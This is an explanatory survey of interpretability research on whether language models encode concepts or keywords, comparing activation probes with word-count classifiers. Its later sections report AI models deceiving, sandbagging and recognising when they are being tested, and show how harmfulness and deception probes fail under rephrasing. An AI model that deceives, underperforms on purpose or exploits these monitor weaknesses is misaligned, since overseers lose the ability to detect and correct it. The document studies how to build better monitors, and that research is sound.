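# Do language models represent concepts or match keywords? Evidence from layers and attention heads

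## What would count as a concept, and what as a keyword

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to work out how a model arrives at its output. One of their questions is whether the activations depend on what a passage means or only on which words it contains.

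"How can I kill a Python process?" is a programmer's question about stopping a running program, while "How can I kill a person?" is a request for help with murder. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains many contrasts of this kind, written to find models that refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word. If a model answers the first request and refuses the second, its internal state must differ between the two.

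That difference could be quite shallow. The word "person" occurs in only one of the requests, so a detector for that single word would separate them. So would a detector for the phrase "kill a person", or a pattern that responds to any intent to harm a human being. We need further requests to distinguish these possibilities.

| Request | Word "kill" | Word "person" | Phrase "kill a person" | Intent to harm a human |
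|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a Python process? | yes | no | no | no |
| How can I kill a person? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| How can I help a person? | no | yes | no | no |
| How can I end my neighbour's life? | no | no | no | yes |

### A scale from keyword to concept

Keyword matching means responding to particular words or short word sequences, regardless of what the whole passage means. The detectors for "kill" and "person" are the clearest examples.

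An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent words, tokens or characters. A system that relies on n-gram correlation predicts a continuation or label from the sequences that usually occur with it. For example, it might have recorded that "dog" follows "The best pet is a" more often than "cat" does. Unlike a list of single words, it captures word order and some context, but it still depends on the exact strings in its training data.

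A concept representation is an internal pattern that persists when the same meaning is worded differently and changes when the meaning changes, even if the wording barely does. The last column of the table describes such a pattern.

The border between keywords and concepts is not sharp. Lengthening the n-grams, allowing gaps in them or adding synonyms each makes a keyword detector behave more like a concept. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical study of interpretability results, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a hierarchy of mechanisms, with memorised passages, n-gram statistics and rules of thumb that exploit shallow correlations near the bottom. They argue that a single model can use mechanisms from several levels, and that the useful question is which of them performs a given task.

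### Three tests

A pattern passes the *rewording test* if it stays active when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the opening notes of a course on interpretability, describes concepts as invariants, structures that persist when someone rephrases or translates a text. Beckmann and Queloz cite a pattern that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet and named after the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A pattern that only matches a long list of synonyms could also stay active through many paraphrases, so a paraphrase is strong evidence only if it avoids the words that such a list would plausibly contain.

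A pattern passes the *minimal-change test* if it responds differently to two texts that have nearly the same words but different meanings. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so any count of single words gives them the same score. The test also catches patterns that are too broad. A detector for famous landmarks would respond to any rewording of "Golden Gate Bridge", but it would respond just as strongly to the Eiffel Tower. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet therefore checked that their Golden Gate Bridge pattern reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present.

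A pattern passes the *use test* if the model's output depends on it. Much of the evidence about internal patterns comes from probes, which cannot show whether the output depends on a pattern. A linear probe takes the activations at one place in the model, a vector $x$, and computes the score $w \cdot x + b$. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from examples labelled for some property, and a positive score means that the probe classifies the text as having that property. The weights $w$ give a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far $x$ lies along it.

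The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode properties as directions in activation space. Beckmann and Queloz see both empirical and theoretical support for it. A model can fit in more directions than its vectors have dimensions if the directions overlap a little, but then activating one property faintly activates others. One tool for disentangling them is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

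Probes can mislead in two ways. First, the labelled examples may fail to isolate the property. A probe trained to distinguish texts about politicians from other texts may learn to detect "political" or "person" instead of "politician". Second, even when a probe detects the right property, its success shows only that $x$ contains the information. Beckmann and Queloz report a sceptic's comparison with a climate model, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a well-informed classifier could detect them from its numbers.

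Observing more runs of the model does not show whether it uses a direction. Suppose that activation along some direction is high whenever a request is harmful, and that the model refuses whenever a request is harmful. The direction may cause the refusal, or the text may cause both by separate routes, and the observations would be the same. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by changing the direction while leaving the text alone, which is why the use test needs an intervention. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution or replace it with an average. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. In steering, they add a direction to the activations.

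Researchers studied Othello-GPT first by probing its activations and then by altering them. Li and colleagues trained this small model on transcripts of the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules, and then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations. Linear probes did badly, while non-linear ones reached error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also succeed if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". These results did not rule out that the internal board was a by-product the model didn't use to choose moves. Both groups then changed the activations to flip or erase a disc, and the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

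Interventions can also push a pattern far outside its normal range. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge pattern at ten times its usual maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strengths.

### How words reach one another in a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each token in a learned table. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. In some designs, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, the starting value also includes a vector for the token's position. Other designs introduce position later, during attention.

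The residual streams then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each component reads the stream and adds its output to it. At any depth the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate through it.

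An attention head copies information from earlier positions into the current one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give its computation in two steps, here in lightly simplified notation:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

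Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at that position or an earlier one. The model learns the four matrices $W$ in training. The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query and $x_j W_K$ is the key, and their dot product is large when the two match. $d$ is the number of entries in each of these vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced transformers, divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because very large products could leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. The softmax function turns the scaled products into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the values, $x_j W_V$, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it copies.

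Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head that specialises in adjectives could match the query at "creature" with the keys at "scared" and "winged" and copy their content to "creature". The model would then be more likely to predict "fly" or "dart" as the next word than "stroll".

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Models also rescale each vector separately before passing it to a component.

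Under these definitions, a position can get information about two or more tokens together only through attention, in the present layer or an earlier one. Before the first attention step, the vector at position $i$ depends only on token $i$ and, in some designs, on the number $i$. The MLP and the rescaling use only the vector at that position. Attention is the only step whose formula contains $x_j$ for some other position $j$. Without attention heads, "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I help a person?" would have the same vector at "person" in any given layer.

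Elhage and colleagues analyze the smallest models. A model with no layers predicts the next token from the current one, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". A single layer of attention heads, without an MLP, adds what they call skip-trigrams, in which one earlier token, at any distance, combines with the current token to change the odds of the next. The philosopher Ben Levinstein gives the example "keep … in mind": if "keep" has occurred anywhere before and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely. With two layers, heads in the second can use information that heads in the first have moved, as induction heads do when they continue a repeated passage. Attention is thus necessary for any meaning that spans several words, but it is far from sufficient for a concept, because a skip-trigram is still a pattern of particular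 words.

The two requests about killing are identical up to "How can I kill a". Because $j \le i$, no head can carry information backwards from later words, so the activations at each of those positions are the same in both requests, at every layer. A probe at "kill" therefore cannot distinguish the process from the person. The activations can first differ at "Python" or "person", so any representation that combines the act with its object must form at that position or later.

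### Why "not good" defeats a sum of word weights

Transport alone does not yet combine meanings, and negation shows why. Consider a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, adds the weights up and calls a text positive if the total is above zero. It should accept "good" and "not bad" and reject "bad" and "not good". Let $p$ be +1 if the text contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad", and let $n$ be 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise. A weight of −2 for "not" looks promising at first:

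| Text | $p$ | $n$ | Correct sign | Sum: $p - 2n$ | With a product: $p - 2np$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 0 | + | +1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | 0 | − | −1 | −1 |
| not good | +1 | 1 | − | −1 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | + | −3 | +1 |

The sum's score for "not bad" is far off, and no other choice of weights would fix the problem. "Good" must weigh more than "bad" to score the single words correctly. But "not" adds the same amount to "not good" and "not bad", so "bad" would have to weigh more than "good" to score those phrases correctly. The product $np$ removes this conflict because "not" can then lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad".

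The same argument applies to a linear probe on the average of a text's starting vectors. When $x$ is an average, $w \cdot x$ is the average of $w \cdot x_i$ over the words, so the probe again gives each word one fixed number. If a linear probe separates the four phrases in a later layer, a non-linear step in the model must already have combined the words.

A transformer can do this with one attention head and two units in an MLP. The head copies $n$ from "not" to the position of the adjective, where $p$ already is. One unit computes $\max(0,\, p + n - 1)$, which equals 1 for "not good" and 0 for the other three phrases. The other computes $\max(0,\, n - p - 1)$, which equals 1 only for "not bad". The MLP subtracts 2 from the score when the first unit is on and adds 2 when the second is. This circuit is hypothetical, but Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that MLPs in real models can handle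 negation similarly, by reducing the activation of the negated feature.

A table of bigrams can also get these four phrases right, so success on them does not prove that a model has a concept of negation. The table keeps the weights of +1 and −1 for the adjectives, gives "not" a weight of zero, and adds −2 for the bigram "not good" and +2 for "not bad". The two MLP units do exactly this if the head attends only one position back.

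The table fails when a word comes between "not" and the adjective. Putting "not" in front of "very good" or "very bad" adds the same two items, the word "not" and the bigram "not very", so both scores move by the same amount, although one should fall and the other should rise. Adding trigrams fixes this, but they fail when a second word intervenes. A pattern with a gap, "not … good", works at any distance but wrongly matches "It is not expensive, and the food is good". Correct behaviour on negations of many forms and lengths, including "hardly" and "far from", would favour a concept if the same internal pattern were at work in all of them.

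### Two views of what models do

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding requires internal features that connect different manifestations of one entity or property. State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features that match the facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also requires tracking facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that unifies many separate facts. They see grokking as a sign that training can lead towards such mechanisms. In grokking, a network that has long mostly memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones.

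The contrast between keyword and concept concerns the conceptual tier, where Beckmann and Queloz look for sensitivity (the rewording test), specificity (the minimal-change test), and a causal role that the model uses to succeed at its task (the use test). The philosophy of concepts adds the condition that there must be a difference between applying a concept correctly and applying it wrongly. Some philosophers hold that outside assessment is enough for this. Others require that the internal state have the function of representing its object, and Mollo and Millière argue that training, as a form of selection, supplies such functions. Measuring activations does not settle which of these accounts is right.

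The opposing view is that models succeed by exploiting superficial statistics. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this view, cite Bender and Koller among its sources and say it treats a language model as a traditional n-gram model at an unprecedented scale. Such a model resembles Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that appears intelligent because it looks up its replies in an immense table. In a passage that Levinstein quotes, Murray Shanahan writes that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi is.

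These two claims need different evidence. The claim about n-grams is about how a model works, so a pattern that passed all three tests would be strong evidence against it for the task in question. Beckmann and Queloz add that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. Shanahan's claim is about what should be called knowledge. He could accept that such a pattern exists and still deny that the model knows anything, because on his account only the people who ask the questions see how a predicted sentence relates to the truth.

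Levinstein thinks that evidence from inside models may answer even this worry. He cites work by Burns, Ye and colleagues, who added "Yes" to one copy of each yes/no question and "No" to another, then looked for a function of the activations that gave the two copies probabilities summing to about one. The function was fairly accurate about which answers were true, carried over to other datasets, and was more accurate than the models' own written answers. Levinstein still has some doubts about whether it captures beliefs. These checks are relevant to the rewording test, but they don't settle the use test because none of them changes an activation.

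Beckmann and Queloz accept that simpler mechanisms persist alongside the more sophisticated ones. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board late in a game, when few squares remain, and they suspected that simpler rules of thumb took over. The same pattern could therefore pass the use test in the middle of a game and fail it near the end.

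## Comparing probes with classifiers that see only the words

A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly may only be detecting keywords, because a model's activations carry information about a text's words as well as its meaning. Researchers can check for this by giving the same task to a classifier that sees only the words. If that classifier does just as well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents a concept.

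### How the comparison works

The researchers collect texts and label each one, for example as harmful or harmless. They run the texts through the model and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens. They then train a probe to predict the labels from these vectors.

Next they train a text-only baseline on the same texts and labels. It represents each text by its counts of words or n-grams. Multinomial naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers of this kind, estimates how common each word is in the two classes and computes

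$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w c_w \log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Here $c_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text, and a positive score means "harmful". Another common baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which are word counts scaled so that words found in fewer texts count more. Both classifiers learn one weight per vocabulary item and add up the weighted counts, so they have the same trouble with negation as any sum of word weights.

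Finally, the researchers test both classifiers on texts that neither saw in training. An in-distribution test uses texts held out from the training collections. An out-of-distribution test uses texts from a different source, where the words associated with each label in training may no longer predict it.

Some studies report accuracy, which depends on the score threshold above which the classifier labels a text harmful. Others report AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. Because AUC doesn't use a threshold, it can stay high when all of a probe's scores are lower on a new dataset than in training, even if its accuracy falls sharply.

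When a probe outperforms a text classifier, the gap shows only that the probe extracts more than that particular classifier does. The model computes its activations from the text, so a probe never has information that the text lacks, and a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. A word-count classifier trained on texts that contain "murder" has no weight for "slay" if that word appears only in the test texts. The model's starting vectors for the two words are probably similar, so a probe trained on one might work on the other without relying on any combination of words.

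### Control tasks

In 2019, before the current debate about safety, John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued that a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. They proposed a control task, which measures how well a probe does when the training data are made meaningless, for instance by shuffling the labels.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used controls of this kind on probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts on a shared template, so that sentence structure would not reveal the label. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. On Llama-3-8B, a probe at layer 15 detected ambition with 91% accuracy. When they randomised the labels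 or the input tokens during training, accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50%.

The probe was therefore not just fitting arbitrary labels. But a probe on the average of the starting vectors, before any attention step, reached 87% accuracy. Such a probe gives each word one fixed number, as a word-count classifier does, so words like "aim" could account for most of its accuracy. Shuffling the labels cannot reveal this, because it separates the labels from both the words and their meanings.

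Abdelwahab and colleagues use longer texts to argue that the model goes beyond a bag of words. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences expressed ambition, the output of a probe applied to the latest token rose above 0.5 during those two sentences and then fell. A probe applied to the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. This is fairly weak evidence, since a long average dilutes any signal, and the output of a keyword detector that used only recent words would also rise and fall.

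### Probes for harmful requests that follow the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security* (2025; published in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues made the most detailed case that probes for harmful requests match surface patterns. They tested seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their harmless texts came from the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly and the question sets SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. Their harmful texts came from AdvBench, ForbiddenQuestions, BeaverTailsEval, JailbreakBench, StrongReject, MaliciousInstruct and HarmBench. They trained each probe on the residual stream at the last token of the last layer, using a support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

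On in-distribution data, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. Naive Bayes on single words, word pairs or word triples scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the same splits, and mostly above 0.95. These datasets are so easy to tell apart by vocabulary that near-perfect accuracy on them is almost uninformative. The probes and naive Bayes may still use different cues, because two classifiers can reach the right answers in different ways.

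In the more revealing out-of-distribution test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca together with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on three unseen datasets. The probes trained with BeaverTailsEval recognised only 10.5% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 12.1% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. The probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions did even worse. The table shows the share of each test set that the probes flagged as harmful. A perfect probe would flag none of Dolly and all of HarmBench and AdvBench.

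| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

For four of the seven models, the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful requests from either benchmark. Grammar could explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate them by detecting questions. Most AdvBench and HarmBench requests are instructions, while Dolly contains many questions. Wang and colleagues did not isolate this cue, but they tested for phrasing in general.

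One study used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests plus Alpaca or Dolly were then applied to these cleaned versions. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned texts as harmless. They failed the minimal-change test because they still flagged most texts after the dangerous words were gone. The phrasing around those words can explain this result, but the words themselves cannot.

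When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned texts, the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes depend on phrasing. But the probes may simply classify any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless, since the same kind of probe also classified most of HarmBench as harmless when HarmBench was not in its training data. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would have shown whether the probes could still detect those.

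Alarming words also affected the probes' results. On the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of prompts.

Wang and colleagues found similar failures across layers, types of classifier, and chat and base models. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all scored above 94% in distribution but recognised between 23% and 46% of AdvBench. At the first layer, the last token has been through at most one round of attention, so fairly shallow patterns must be enough to separate the training sets. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the cleaned texts, as the support vector machine had. Out-of-distribution results differed little between chat models and their base models, though the base models did slightly better in two of the three pairs.

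### What the probe learned and what the model encodes

Wang and colleagues showed that their probes had learned phrasing instead of harmfulness. The models may still represent harmfulness. Phrasing alone predicted the label in the training data, so training would not favor harmfulness over phrasing even if the probes could detect both.

As a simplified example, suppose that the model encodes a text's phrasing and its harmfulness in perpendicular directions, and that phrasing has three times the effect on the activations. The activations are then $x = (3s,\ h)$. Here $s$ is +1 if the text is phrased like the harmful training examples and −1 if it is phrased like the harmless ones. Similarly, $h$ is +1 if the text really is harmful and −1 if it is not.

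In training, $s$ and $h$ always agree, so every example lies at one of two points, $(3, 1)$ or $(-3, -1)$. A support vector machine picks the boundary farthest from both points, which is perpendicular to the line between them. Its weights are therefore proportional to $(3, 1)$, which gives the score $3 \cdot 3s + 1 \cdot h = 9s + h$. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ would depend only on harmfulness, but the training data give no reason to choose it.

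| Text | $s$ | $h$ | Learned probe: $9s + h$ | Harmfulness only: $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, as in training | +1 | +1 | +10 | +1 |
| Harmless request, as in training | −1 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| "Cleaned" request | +1 | −1 | +8 | −1 |
| Harmful request phrased like a harmless one | −1 | +1 | −8 | +1 |

The model in this sketch encodes harmfulness perfectly, yet the learned probe flags the cleaned request and misses the rephrased harmful one, as the real probes did. If the model did not encode harmfulness at all, the score would be $9s$ and the probe would make the same errors. We therefore cannot infer from these errors whether a model encodes harmfulness.

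Wang and colleagues think that the models do understand harmfulness. When asked directly whether a text was harmful, three of the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the texts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. These include datasets on which the probes had collapsed, so the models can evidently work out the answer. But these datasets also differ in vocabulary, and the test left out the cleaned texts and XSTest, which would be harder to sort by words. A model might also compute harmfulness only when asked about it, whereas the probes read activations from the request alone, without that question.

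A better test is to break the correlation in the training data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Earlier probes had learned to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, but benchmarks tend to have a fixed layout, such as a multiple-choice template, that can reveal the label. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the same distinction, using texts matched for length. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary user messages as tests once another model had rewritten them in a benchmark layout, but it classified none of the conversational test items as tests. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe was detecting layout.

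Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout. At the same layer of the same model, this probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all of the conversational test items. The activations therefore contained useful information that the first probe had not used. It is less clear what that information is, because the second probe's test items came from the same collections as its training items. The conversational items came from a dialogue dataset called MuTual and the ordinary messages from ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to tell the collections apart by topic. A word-count classifier on the same four groups would have been a useful check.

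Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same pattern for deception. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on those three datasets, using only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most, reached 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869.

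Those higher scores do not yet show a shared representation, because each new probe could have relied on cues specific to its own dataset. Yoo and Skapars therefore learned the weights from the role-playing data alone and used the other datasets only to choose which directions the probe could use. With about 15 directions, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. So some directions capture a contrast that holds across datasets, but an ordinary probe puts too much weight on other directions. These scores are an upper bound because choosing the directions required labels from the target datasets. When a language model chose the directions without those labels, by reading examples of what activated them, the AUC was 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

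More than one direction can also fit the training data for a harmfulness probe. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, then removed that probe's direction from the activations. New probes still separated the harmful from the harmless texts with high accuracy. These results don't show which direction represents harm. The harmless examples were ten prompts from Alpaca, and either the removed direction or the new one could have encoded how Alpaca's prompts are phrased.

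### Prompts with alarming words on both sides

A text-only comparison is informative only if the words don't give away the label. XSTest nearly meets this condition. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as homonyms, figurative language and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts that reuse the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest to train probes on four base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants.

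Tsatsos grouped each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, making eight groups. In each of eight folds, Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the remaining one. The questions about killing a process and killing a person were therefore always both in the training set or both in the test set, and the probe could not succeed by remembering prompts of the type it was tested on. The probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream, averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos chose its layer using only the training groups.

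The text-only classifiers were logistic regressions on TF-IDF values, trained and tested on the same folds as the probes. Single words gave an AUC of 0.679, and adding word pairs raised it only to 0.680. Sequences of three to five characters did best, at 0.728, and prompt length alone was at chance. The probes had AUCs from 0.878 to 0.931, and each beat the best text classifier in all eight folds.

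| | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

These probes use information that word counts miss, but that information need not be a combination of meanings. For instance, the two prompts about killing differ only in their object. A word-count classifier can't use "person" if the word never appeared in training. But the starting vectors for words about people probably resemble one another, so a probe could learn from other prompts that requests mentioning people tend to be unsafe. A probe trained on averaged starting vectors, like the one Abdelwahab and colleagues used, would show how much of the gap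 comes from this similarity, but Tsatsos's baselines do not include one.

Tsatsos also tested the XSTest-trained classifiers on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors. The test used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as benign, and 655 that it classified as toxic. The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama-3.1-8B the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the benign prompts from OR-Bench. They flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

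The probes' scores depend heavily on the choice of harmless examples. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with the Alpaca instructions instead of the alarming but harmless ones, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. An evaluation on those two sets alone would have made the probes look excellent, even though the toxic prompts were the same in both comparisons. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

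The scores also shifted between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A similar shift may explain some of the collapse Wang and colleagues observed, since they report accuracy at a fixed threshold, but it cannot explain why some of their probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after the model is trained further. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The old probes still worked about as well as before, with changes in AUC of −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. Much as in control tasks, Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such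 as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the reasoning models, these had turned by similar amounts. Further training largely preserved the signal that the probes read, but it could have preserved a keyword signal just as well as a concept.

Tsatsos names several limits. The probes were trained on only 450 prompts. Any two folds share six of their seven training groups, so the uncertainty intervals on XSTest are too narrow. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation and may be wrong. All four models belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and each probe is linear and reads a single layer. No experiment changed an activation, so the results do not address the use test.

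### Truth, deception and awareness of being tested

Some properties are easier to detect from words alone than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, where insults and stock phrases are enough to recognise most examples. On sentiment it reached 0.83, while a probe transferred from another model without new labels reached 0.97. The TF-IDF classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled examples of the evaluation data. Sentiment depends more on negation and sarcasm, which a classifier that adds up word weights handles poorly.

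Datasets for truth can leak their labels in less obvious ways. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers to questions, that uses only six surface features, including negation, hedging and length. None of the features measures whether an answer is correct, but the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.715, which fell to 0.641 without the count of negations. A truth probe with an AUC of 0.7 on this benchmark might therefore be detecting little more than cautious wording.

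Word counts can also be too weak a baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's query calls for, and compared them with word counts, n-grams and E5, a separate neural network that turns a whole sentence into a vector. On ordinary queries the probes were right 92.5% to 94% of the time, against 83% to 86% for the baselines. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes scored 60% to 62% and the baselines 36% to 39%. E5, at 37%, did no better than word counts, at 39%. A sentence encoder should pick up similarities in meaning between single words, so E5's low score makes it less likely that these similarities explain the whole gap. The probes' drop of about 30 points suggests that they also relied considerably on wording.

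The evidence on deception is mixed. *The Point of No Return* (2026) concerns the moment in a model's written reasoning when the model becomes committed to deceiving. TF-IDF classifiers predicted this moment at near chance, whether they saw only the current sentence or all the reasoning up to that point, while probes found a useful signal in the activations. Vocabulary therefore probably doesn't explain the probes' success.

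Other deception probes respond to surface features of deceptive text. *Position* (2026) tested probes on honest texts that share these features, such as wrong answers that a user openly requested as a game, or a deceptive line that the model translates or recites as an actor would. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive, so they seem to detect falsehoods but not the intent to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally written examples failed when the style changed, but that adding four styles to the training data made them work on styles they had not seen. More varied training data also removed a shortcut in Devbunova's second probe.

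Even then, the probes in that study detected that a model was under instructions to deceive, but could not detect whether it had done so. Instructions seem to matter a great deal in general. The design of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across the 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), far more than the choice of layer or training data did.

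Studies of evaluation awareness show why a baseline must be able to detect the suspected shortcut. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe reached an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. The researchers concluded that their probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. But neither baseline could have recognised a multiple-choice template, the cue that misled Devbunova's first probe. Probes also transfer poorly between datasets. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below chance on a second.

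The strongest counter-example comes from probes for high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write their training examples and noticed that the first ones relied too much on particular words. They then varied the tone, length, language and style, and used a classifier based on word counts to find and discard examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

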